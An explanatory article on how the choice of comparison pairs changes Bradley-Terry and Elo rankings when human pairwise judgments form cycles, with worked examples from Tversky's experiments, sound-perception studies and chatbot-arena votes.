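# How the choice of comparison pairs shapes rankings when human judgments are intransitive

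## Pairwise judgments, cycles and one-number scores

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two items, such as essays, wines, photographs or chatbot answers, and picks one. In sport, the items are players, and the result of a game replaces the judge's choice. A statistical model converts many such results, usually from many judges, into one number per item, and sorting the items by that number gives a ranking. Chess federations use this method to rate players, educational researchers use it to grade students' work, and developers of language models use it to train and rank their systems.

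Scoring each item with a single number works only if the judgments are consistent enough for the scores to reproduce them, which they may not be. Suppose most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they are called intransitive, and every possible ranking of the three items contradicts at least one of them. A scoring model still returns three scores, and the resulting ranking doesn't reveal the cycle.

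### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Judges could instead give each item a mark out of ten, but they do not share a scale. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), direct rating needs careful training, and even then the scale can differ between participants, or shift for one participant from day to day. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, raise the same problem with the simplest rating, the thumbs-up, because two people can both give one and mean different things. The judgment "A is better than B" leaves less room for such differences in meaning.

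Comparisons also seem to be more accurate, at least per answer. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers (how far apart are these two cities?), while others judged which of two numbers was larger. The researchers converted the numeric answers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for estimating. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, at 29% against 31%, but those had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement among judges. Comparing was also faster in every task. The median participant finished the distance task in 84 seconds by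 comparing and in 305 by estimating.

A drawback of pairwise comparison is that each judgment carries only one bit of information, so the organiser needs many of them. The information is also only relative. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, notes that "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'". The number of possible pairs grows quickly, since n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten items and 4,950 for a hundred. With a limited budget, a person or an algorithm has to choose which pairs to ask about. This choice matters even when the judgments are perfectly consistent. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of comparing what turn out to be the two worst items, which can settle the order of those two but add almost nothing to the search for the best.

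### From counted wins to scores

A preference query is one request to a judge to choose between two items. The input to a scoring model is a table showing, for each pair, how many queries the judges answered and how often each item won. The simplest models use only these counts, without information about who the judges were.

Behind the counts stands a win probability for each pair, the chance p that one item wins a query against the other. "A beats B 70% of the time" means that p is 0.7 for A against B, and therefore 0.3 for B against A. (The formulas here leave out ties.) Most of the arithmetic gets easier after a change of scale. The odds of winning are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

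log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A win probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.847 and 90% has 2.197. Swapping the two items flips the sign, so 30% has −0.847.

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item i a score s(i) and assumes that the log-odds of one item over another equal the difference of their scores:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = s(i) − s(j), or equivalently p = 1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i)))

where p is the probability that i beats j. A score lead of 0.847 thus means a 70% chance of winning, wherever on the scale the two items sit. Only differences count. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so analysts usually make the scores sum to zero.

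*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it has since been applied to journal citations, wine tasting and animal behaviour. Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models, uses it to turn those votes into a leaderboard (Arena, *FAQ*).

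Maximum likelihood fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Under these scores, each item's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. Two items with equal numbers of queries and wins can therefore get different scores if one met stronger opponents.

Elo, the rating method that Arpad Elo devised for chess, reaches nearly the same scores by a different road. It adjusts two ratings after every game instead of processing all the games at once. For a player i with rating R(i) against a player j with rating R(j):

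expected score E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) / 400))

new R(i) = old R(i) + K × (S − E)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. If both players have the same K, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 rating points. The rules of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), set K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. The rules use a printed table for E that differs slightly from the formula. A score of 70% corresponds to a lead of 149 points in the table and 147 in the formula.

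Suppose A is 147 points ahead of B and K is 20. The formula expects A to score 0.7, so a win earns A 6 points and a loss costs 14. If A wins 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average (0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × 14), and the gap stays roughly where it is. With a smaller gap A would gain on average, and with a larger one A would lose. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe the update as gradient descent, the standard technique for reducing a model's prediction error in small steps. With a fixed K, every new result keeps moving the ratings, so they don't exactly match Bradley-Terry scores. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that scores updated step by step do not converge to the true ones, whereas scores fitted to the whole batch of answers do, if true scores exist.

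### Inconsistency without a cycle

The condition "provided that true scores exist" can fail even when there are no cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out the usual grades of consistency. They concern any three items X, Y and Z such that X wins at least half of its queries against Y, and Y wins at least half of its queries against Z.

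- Weak stochastic transitivity: X wins at least half of its queries against Z.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y, and at least as often as Y beats Z. (A moderate grade asks only that X beat Z as often as the smaller of those two figures.)
- Additivity: the log-odds of X over Z equal the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes additivity, since its score differences add up in this way. Additivity implies strong transitivity, which implies weak transitivity, but neither converse holds.

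Suppose X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time. The grade of transitivity then depends on how often X beats Z. At 40%, the three form a cycle. At 50% or more, there is no cycle and weak transitivity holds, and at 70% or more, strong transitivity holds as well. Additivity holds only if the log-odds of X beating Z equal the sum of the other two, 0.847 + 0.847 ≈ 1.69, which corresponds to a win probability of about 84.5%. If X beats Z 75% of the time, the order X, Y, Z is clear, but no three additive scores can reproduce all three win probabilities.

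*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores. In its example, the first of three players is slightly favored against both of the others, and the second is heavily favored against the third. If the first player wins 55% of games against each opponent, the second wins 95% against the third, and each pair plays 100 games, the first player can expect 55 + 55 = 110 wins and the second 45 + 95 = 140. The fitted scores therefore place the second player on top, above a player who is favored against everyone. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. It would mislead someone predicting the game between the top two, but it may suit someone who wants the player with the most wins against this particular field.

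Hamilton and colleagues give another form of additivity, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955 and is easier to picture. If each of the three pairs is queried once, additivity means that the answers "X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X" are exactly as probable as the same circle in reverse. In the additive case above (70%, 70%, 84.5%), each circle has a probability of about 7.6%, so roughly 15% of such rounds produce circular answers by chance, even though the judgments fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. This is why a cycle is defined by majority preferences and not by single answers.

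### The running example

The running example is a triad, meaning three items and the three pairs they form. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they are similar to those in a real triad that Balduzzi and colleagues examined among programs that play the board game Go. A version of AlphaGo that relied on one kind of neural network (a value network) beat a version that relied on another (a policy network) 70% of the time. The policy version beat a third program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings for a pool of eight programs, including these three, predicted the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

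In the running example, the log-odds are 0.847 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities if and only if the log-odds around every triad sum to zero. Here they sum to 2.100, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three probabilities.

The same work gives a recipe for separating what scores can express from what they cannot. An item's score is the average of its log-odds against all the items, counting 0 for the item against itself:

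- A: (0 + 0.847 − 0.405) / 3 = 0.147
- B: (−0.847 + 0 + 0.847) / 3 = 0
- C: (0.405 − 0.847 + 0) / 3 = −0.147

Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

| Link | Win probability | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

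The cyclic part is 0.700 on each link, one third of 2.100, and runs in the same direction around the triad. The score differences are the least-squares fit with all pairs weighted equally, meaning that no other set of scores leaves a smaller sum of squared remainders. Because the weights are equal, the split between score differences and cyclic part depends only on the judgments, not on which pairs an organiser queries.

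*The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) works out how large the cyclic part must be to produce a cycle among three items with evenly spaced scores. Strong transitivity fails once the cyclic part exceeds half the step between neighbouring scores, but weak transitivity fails, and a cycle appears, only once it exceeds twice the step. A set of judgments can therefore have a sizeable cyclic part and no cycle. In the running example, the step is 0.147 and the cyclic part is nearly five times as large, well above the threshold for a cycle. The room for cyclic structure grows with the number of items. Ten items have 45 log-odds; scores account for only 9 independent numbers among them, and the other 36 belong to the cyclic part.

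The scores from the split serve as a reference, and a fitting program returns slightly different ones. Okahara and colleagues warn that with win-loss data the Bradley-Terry fit need not recover the score-difference part exactly, even from a perfectly balanced set of queries, because the fit depends on the nonlinear relation between log-odds and probabilities. In the running example, equal numbers of queries on the three pairs give fitted scores of 0.134, 0 and −0.134, close to the split's 0.147, 0 and −0.147. Both sets rank A first and predict that A beats C about 57% of the time, but the judges choose A over C 40% of the time.

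### What the organiser asked

The comparison graph is a network in which the points are items and a link joins each pair that judges compared at least once. If judges compare all three pairs of the running example, the graph is a triangle; if they never compare A with C, it is a line from A through B to C. The graph has to be connected, because if two groups of items have no link between them, the data contain no information about how one group's scores relate to the other's. For the scores to be finite, each group must also have at least one win over the other, however the items are divided into two groups. An item that has won all its queries violates this condition, and its fitted score goes to infinity.

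The pairing distribution is the share of all queries that goes to each pair. With three items, a balanced design gives each pair a third of the queries, while a design that seldom compares A and C might give that pair 10% and the other two 45% each. A fixed schedule can set these shares in advance, or they can result from adaptive selection, in which an algorithm or a tournament rule picks the next pair based on earlier answers.

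If additivity holds, the pairing distribution affects how precise the scores are but not the values they approach as answers accumulate. Without additivity, those values can also depend on the pairing distribution, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved for Elo in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*. The 70%, 70% and 60% in the running example are then not enough to determine the scores of A, B and C, and the ranking can depend on how often the organiser asked about each pair.

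## How often human judgments form cycles, and why

The effect of the pairing distribution depends on how far real judgments depart from additivity, and on whether they depart far enough to form cycles. A cycle in a table of answers can arise by chance when there are few answers. It can also arise because one judge weighs different features in different pairs, or because several judges are each consistent but disagree with one another. Or circumstances may have changed between queries, and the same judge's preferences with them. More queries usually eliminate a cycle that arose by chance, but they make the other kinds clearer.

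### Chance and mistakes

Chance produces many cycles when the items are close. Suppose three items are equally good, every query is a coin toss, and each pair gets an odd number of queries. The majorities can then fall in eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such triads show a majority cycle however many queries they get. If the items differ at all, enough queries will reveal the true order, but close pairs need many. A pair with a win probability of 52% needs about 1,700 queries before the majority has a 95% chance of favoring the better item.

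Individual judges also contradict themselves when a task is hard. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data*, analysed an experiment with 12 synthetic sounds derived from the recorded motion of a cellist's bow. Each of 46 listeners heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs, chosen at random, and picked the sound that more strongly suggested human movement. The answers of 37 listeners (80%) contained at least one cycle. This share is high partly because each listener had many chances to be inconsistent, since 30 random pairs include all three comparisons for about 20 sets of three sounds on average.

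Crispino and colleagues model these cycles as mistakes. They assume that every listener has a personal ranking of the 12 sounds, and that rankings further from the group's shared ranking are rarer. For each pair, the listener has a fixed probability, below one half, of reporting the reverse of their personal ranking. In a second version of the model, mistakes are more likely between sounds that are close together in that ranking. Both versions assume that listeners have consistent rankings, so a good fit can't prove that they do. No listener was asked to compare the same pair twice, so we can't tell whether a given cycle came from a mistake or a stable preference.

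### One judge, several features

A person can also produce a cycle without making any mistake. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows test scores are imprecise. If two applicants differ by more than 3 IQ points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of experience, but Z to X because of IQ.

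Cycles can also arise without a threshold. Tversky considered people who compare items feature by feature and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more features, such choices are sure to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to the size of the difference. If a judge gives a large difference more or less than its proportional weight, some set of items will produce a cycle.

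To test whether people choose this way, Tversky built five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by one twenty-fourth and lowered the payoff by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Expected winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between distant ones.

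Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time. The log-odds of these choices sum to 2.99, so the cyclic part is about 1.0 on each link, larger than the 0.700 of the running example. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the cyclic part is about 0.3.

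A second experiment used profiles of college applicants, which Tversky spaced to suit each student's estimated threshold. Among the 15 students he had selected from 36, 30.7% of triads were intransitive, compared with the 19.9% expected under the best-fitting transitive probabilities. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few denied it until they saw the record.

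Tversky chose the items and the participants to find out whether he could produce cycles reliably, so neither experiment measures how common such cycles are. The spacing of the items made a large difference. When he showed 36 new students three sets of gambles, 13 followed the cyclic pattern on the original set, 6 on a set with wider gaps between the chances of winning, and 8 on a set with narrower gaps between the payoffs.

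### Consistent raters with cyclic majorities

Disagreement between people needs no special rule. Three raters are enough:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each majority preference has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.693. A, B and C all have scores of zero, so the log-odds consist entirely of the cyclic part.

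The running example can arise the same way. If 40% of raters rank the items A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B, then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

The sound experiment suggests that real audiences can divide this way. Crispino and colleagues sorted the listeners into three groups of similar size, each with its own typical ranking. The groups differed in how they ranked the sound with the full range of motion (full), the same sound without its changes of pitch (no-pitch), and the same sound played 30% slower (slower). The first group's order was no-pitch, slower, full. The second group's was slower, full, no-pitch, and the third group's was full, no-pitch, slower. If all listeners had voted with their group, the majorities would have formed a cycle, with each comparison decided by roughly two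 to one. Real majorities would be weaker because listeners within a group also differed, and the group rankings are estimates from sparse answers.

The three rankings can also belong to one person at different times. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 20 out of 30 cases. She picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Her order is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up her choices across days.

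### The dispute over Tversky's data

Regenwetter and colleagues used this idea to challenge four decades of claims about intransitive people. In their model, a person's preferences form a consistent ranking at every moment, but the ranking may change from one moment to the next. The model has a consequence that they could test. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However often the ranking changes, the three win probabilities around the circle therefore cannot add up to more than 2:

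p(A over B) + p(B over C) + p(C over A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the reverse circle. For up to five items and forced choices, a mixture of rankings can explain the win probabilities if and only if every triad respects both limits. The running example adds up to 2.0, which is exactly the limit, so a mixture of rankings can still produce it. A second advisor prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C only 70% of the time. These preferences contain no majority cycle, but they add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. A majority cycle is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to show that someone's preferences are inconsistent at a given moment.

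The researchers applied the test to 107 datasets that pooled the answers of many participants, some of them from studies designed to provoke cycles. Only 12 fell outside the limits, and only 4 of those were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers put less weight on this result than on data from single participants, because a person's answers may not have been independent of one another in some of the pooled studies.

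Tversky's own evidence is also weaker under the same scrutiny. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed it in 1985 with a corrected statistical test, only one participant's violation of weak transitivity remained significant. For participant 1, the gambles a, c and e give a sum of 2.15, less than one standard error above the limit of 2. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 again supported Tversky, but the models it compared did not include mixtures of rankings.

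Later experiments have found little support for the threshold rule as a general account of risky choice. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found that few people's choices fit any rule of this family. *Risky decision making* (2016) reviewed the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity and found it not decisive. Singh and Davidov blame much of the controversy on the lack of a proper statistical framework for separating cycles from noise.

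Psychologists want to know whether individuals are irrational. Someone ranking essays or chatbots from pooled answers can leave that question open, because a mixture of consistent rankings yields the same win probabilities, and therefore the same fitted scores, as a population of inconsistent judges. The cause of a cycle matters more when choosing a remedy. An organiser who knows that two groups disagree can rank the items separately for each group, but this would not help with a judge who compares different pairs on different features. The assignment of raters to pairs also matters, because an uneven assignment can create a cycle that would disappear if every rater judged every pair.

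### Large datasets from games and chatbot votes

Rating systems usually have more items than laboratory studies and fewer repeated comparisons of each pair. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large collections of results. Seven came from games: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, renju, StarCraft and Hearthstone, a card game. The eighth consisted of 1,493,621 human votes between 129 language models on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

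Tang and colleagues split each collection at random into two halves. From the first half they computed two extra quantities for every contest, usually the two players' scores, and checked whether these improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the second half. If the model is correct, the extra quantities should improve the fit only by chance. They improved it by more than that in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, renju and StarCraft. The first version of the test did not reject the model on the Arena votes or Hearthstone. A second version, which took its quantities from a model that permits cycles, rejected it on both, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena, so the Bradley-Terry model was rejected on all eight collections.

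None of these rejections establishes a cycle, since additivity can fail without one. The model also fails if players improve or decline during the period, or if voters tell near-copies of a language model apart more sharply than the score gap predicts. The extra quantities in the second test can describe a clear order that is not additive. With a million and a half votes, a test can detect departures from additivity too small to affect any ranking. Testing for transitivity directly would be more informative, but Tang and colleagues note that this is difficult in most such data because most pairs of players never met. Arena's data are denser, averaging about 181 votes for each of 8,256 possible pairs, but a win rate based on 181 votes still has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

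Prediction error is a better measure of the size of the problem. Tang and colleagues had several methods predict each result from the earlier ones and calculated each method's average log loss. Lower is better, and always predicting a 50% chance scores 0.693.

| Votes or games | Elo | Several numbers per item, cycles allowed | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
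| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Methods that allow cycles predict better than Elo in Hearthstone, where the items are 27 types of card deck, but slightly worse on Arena. A shortage of data can't fully explain the Arena result, because even with hindsight, the cyclic model fit the votes hardly better than ordinary scores did. Any cyclic structure in those votes adds little to the prediction of a typical vote.

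### The size of the cyclic part

Smaller tables, in which every pair has votes, show individual cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) looks for the best model without assuming that a full ranking exists. It assumes only that one model beats each of the others more than half the time. The paper checks this assumption on seven tables of human votes between AI models, most from Arena, covering text, images, video and web search. All seven tables have such a winner, but none satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and four contain at least one cycle. In Arena's table for questions about images, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash.

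Gharat and colleagues count any observed majority, however narrow. Their table for image generators compares eight models, labeled A to H. Model A beats every other model with at least 60% of the votes, but B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. The cyclic part on this triad is 0.067, about a tenth of its value in the running example. Chance could easily have produced a cycle with such narrow margins.

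Because the table is complete, the split into score differences and a cyclic part covers all 28 pairs. The scores account for almost 99% of the sum of squared log-odds. The cyclic part has a typical size (root mean square) of about 0.05, which shifts the win probability of an evenly matched pair by just over one percentage point. Its largest value is 0.11, for D against G, where D won 62% of the votes and the scores predict about 59%. Sampling error inflates both cyclic values. With 1,000 votes per pair, it would produce a typical size of about 0.05 even if the underlying preferences were perfectly additive.

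The estimates for human judgments run from 0.05 or less in pooled votes on image generators to about 1.0 for a participant Tversky selected, who chose between gambles he had designed to produce cycles. Pooled votes on everyday items probably lie much nearer the lower end, but one table of eight models is weak evidence for a general figure. Pooling can also hide larger cycles within groups of voters or types of task if those cycles run in opposite directions. Even a small cyclic part can change the order of items with close scores. For example, the image generators B, C, D and E score 0.134, 0.102, 0.107 and 0.091, and the gaps between neighbouring scores are all smaller than the typical cyclic part.

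## How the mix of pairs determines the fitted ranking

Even a cyclic part too small to produce a cycle makes the fitted scores depend on which pairs judges compared. Chance obscures this effect in real data, so it is easier to study with chance removed. Suppose the win probabilities never change and the organiser gives each pair a fixed share of the queries. As the number of queries grows without limit, the scores converge to values that depend only on the win probabilities and the shares.

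### The balance condition

Let p(i,j) be the probability that item i beats item j, and q(i,j) the share of all queries for this pair. Let m(i,j) be the win probability that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the scores.

Elo offers the shortest route to the condition that fixes the scores. In a comparison with j, item i gains K × (1 − m(i,j)) if it wins and loses K × m(i,j) if it doesn't. Since it wins with probability p(i,j), its average change is K × (p(i,j) − m(i,j)). Averaging over all the pairs that might come up gives the expected change in i's rating per query:

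K × Σ q(i,j) × (p(i,j) − m(i,j)), summed over all other items j

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan define the final ratings as those at which this expected change is zero for every item. K then drops out, which leaves the balance condition:

Σ q(i,j) × p(i,j) = Σ q(i,j) × m(i,j), for every item i

The left side is the share of all queries that item i wins, and the right side is the share that the scores predict. With a fixed K, the ratings fluctuate around the values that satisfy the condition. The three researchers chose this definition because they could not establish that the ratings have a long-run distribution. According to Tang and colleagues, David Aldous had proved in 2017 that such a distribution exists.

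Maximum likelihood leads to the same condition. The derivative of the average log-likelihood per query with respect to s(i) is Σ q(i,j) × (p(i,j) − m(i,j)), which must be zero for every item at the maximum. The analysis below therefore applies both to Elo and to a Bradley-Terry fit to the whole batch.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth call the condition the retrodictive criterion because it concerns past results. They trace its appeal to Thomas Jech's 1983 argument that it would be strange to conclude, from a team's results alone, that the team should have won more games than it did. They have a slight reservation about this argument, since a short run of results can be misleading. The criterion also defines expected wins "given the matches played", so the scores depend on the pairing distribution however much data there is.

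The condition involves only each item's total wins, not which opponents it beat. With 100 queries per pair in the running example (70%, 70% and 60% around the cycle), A can expect 70 + 40 = 110 wins, B 30 + 70 = 100 and C 30 + 60 = 90. If 30 results in each pair are reversed, so that A beats B only 40 times, B beats C 40 times and C beats A 30 times, every majority flips and the cycle runs the other way. The totals don't change, so the fitted scores are still 0.134, 0 and −0.134. Perfectly consistent judges who preferred A to B and B to C 53% of the time, and A to C 57% of the time, would also produce these scores.

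### The closest fit to the pairs that judges saw

The same scores are also a best approximation. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the distance between a true win probability p and a prediction m is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The divergence is zero if the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse. The paper proves that the Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it. A pair that makes up 1% of the queries therefore has little influence on the scores, and a pair that judges never compare has none, however wrong its prediction is.

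More data doesn't fix this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of judgments, one additive and one not, designed to have the same best-fitting scores. They trained a small neural network to score the items from up to 131,072 comparisons, and in both cases the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones. At the largest sample size, however, the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the additive judgments and 6.6 points for the non-additive ones. The second error was larger because even the best-fitting scores could not reproduce the non-additive judgments.

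### One solution for each design

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that exactly one set of scores satisfies the balance condition, provided that the comparison graph is connected, no win probability is 0 or 1, and the scores sum to zero. If the graph is not connected, infinitely many sets of scores satisfy the condition.

The proof that a solution exists treats the ratings of all the items as one point in space. If this point is far enough from the centre, the expected update moves it inwards, so a large enough ball around the centre contains the expected next position of every point in the ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and the expected change at this point is zero.

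Their proof that there is only one solution uses geometry, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose two sets of scores both satisfy the condition, and take the group of items whose scores are highest in the second set relative to the first. The model's predictions within this group are the same for both sets. If there are items outside the group, the second set predicts more wins for the group against them. Since the graph is connected, judges compare at least one member of the group with an outsider, so the group's total predicted wins go up. But both sets must predict the number of wins the group actually has. The group must therefore include every item, so the two sets differ by a constant and give the same ranking.

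Each connected design therefore gives a unique set of scores. The main theorem of Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan is that if the log-odds are not additive, at least two of these designs give different scores. The proof has four steps and uses spanning trees, the sparsest designs that still connect all the items. A spanning tree on n items has n − 1 links and exactly one route between any two items.

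1. In a tree, scores can match every queried pair exactly. Give one item a score of zero and work outwards, setting each new item's score so that its difference from its neighbour equals the log-odds of that pair. No loop ever closes, so no contradiction can arise.
2. These scores predict every queried pair correctly, so they satisfy the balance condition, and they are the only ones that do. The difference between any two items is the sum of the log-odds along the route between them.
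3. If additivity fails, some pair of items has two routes with different sums. In a triad, one route is the direct link and the other goes through the third item.
4. Build one tree that contains the first route and another that contains the second. The two designs assign different score differences to the same pair of items.

The trees omit some pairs, but the theorem does not depend on that. The scores change continuously with the shares, so giving each omitted pair a tiny share changes the scores only slightly. An organiser could produce infinitely many different sets of scores by gradually shifting queries from one tree to the other, and almost all of these sets would come from designs that include every pair.

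When judgments are additive, all routes between two items have the same sum, so the argument does not apply. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the estimates then converge to the true scores for a wide range of fixed designs, and they bound the error. Their bound depends partly on the effective resistance between two items, a measure from electrical circuits. If each link is a wire that conducts better the more queries it receives, two items with many short routes between them have a low resistance, and the data determine their score difference more precisely. The bound also depends on how well connected the whole graph is.

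### The running example under eight designs

The running example has three spanning trees. If the organiser asks only about AB and BC, the fitted ranking is A, B, C. Asking only about BC and CA produces B, C, A, and asking only about CA and AB produces C, A, B. Each time, the scores reproduce both queried pairs exactly, so nothing in the data suggests a problem, but the prediction for the third pair is wrong. The model fitted to AB and BC predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

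How the queries are divided between the two pairs does not affect these scores, but the division matters once the organiser includes the third pair, as the other five designs in the table show.

| Share of AB, BC, CA | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking | Predicted wins of A over C (true: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.847 | 0 | −0.847 | A, B, C | 84% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | −0.553 | 0.700 | −0.147 | B, C, A | 40% |
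| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.147 | −0.700 | 0.553 | C, A, B | 40% |
| One third each | 0.134 | 0 | −0.134 | A, B, C | 57% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.512 | 0 | −0.512 | A, B, C | 74% |
| 35%, 25%, 40% | 0.108 | −0.082 | −0.027 | A, C, B | 53% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | −0.034 | 0.168 | −0.134 | B, A, C | 53% |
| 15%, 15%, 70% | −0.104 | 0 | 0.104 | C, B, A | 45% |

All six possible rankings appear, although the win probabilities are the same in every row. B ranks second when the shares are equal, but last even under a nearly balanced division of 35%, 25% and 40%. The ranking in the last row (C, B, A) contradicts two of the three majorities.

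With equal shares, A leads C by 0.27 log-odds. Cutting the CA pair's share to 10% widens this lead to 1.02 because of the balance condition. Each item in a triad has only two opponents, so any wins beyond the number predicted against one opponent must equal the shortfall against the other. A pair's share multiplied by its prediction error is therefore the same for all three pairs. With equal shares, the scores underestimate A against B, B against C and C against A by about 17 percentage points each. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, the first two errors shrink to 7.5 points, and the third, for the pair judged least often, grows to 33.6.

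### The set of reachable scores

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan coined the name "Elotope" for the set of all scores that connected designs can produce. When judgments are additive, this set is a single point. With three items, its shape follows from the rule about shares and errors alone.

Since the three products of share and error are equal, the errors all have the same sign. The predicted log-odds sum to zero round the triad, while the true ones sum to 2.100, so the errors must all be underestimates. The reachable scores therefore satisfy three conditions:

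- s(A) − s(B) is less than 0.847.
- s(B) − s(C) is less than 0.847.
- s(C) − s(A) is less than 0.405.

Conversely, the organiser can reach any scores that meet the three conditions by making each pair's share inversely proportional to its error. On a plot of s(A) − s(B) against s(B) − s(C), these scores fill the inside of a triangle whose corners are the solutions for the three spanning trees. The organiser can also reach the corners, but not the rest of the boundary.

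Any majority cycle among three items can produce all six rankings, not only the example in the table. The three log-odds around the cycle are all positive, so equal scores for A, B and C meet the conditions with some margin. Scores that differ slightly, in any order, therefore meet them too. An organiser who knew the win probabilities could thus choose the shares to obtain any of the six rankings.

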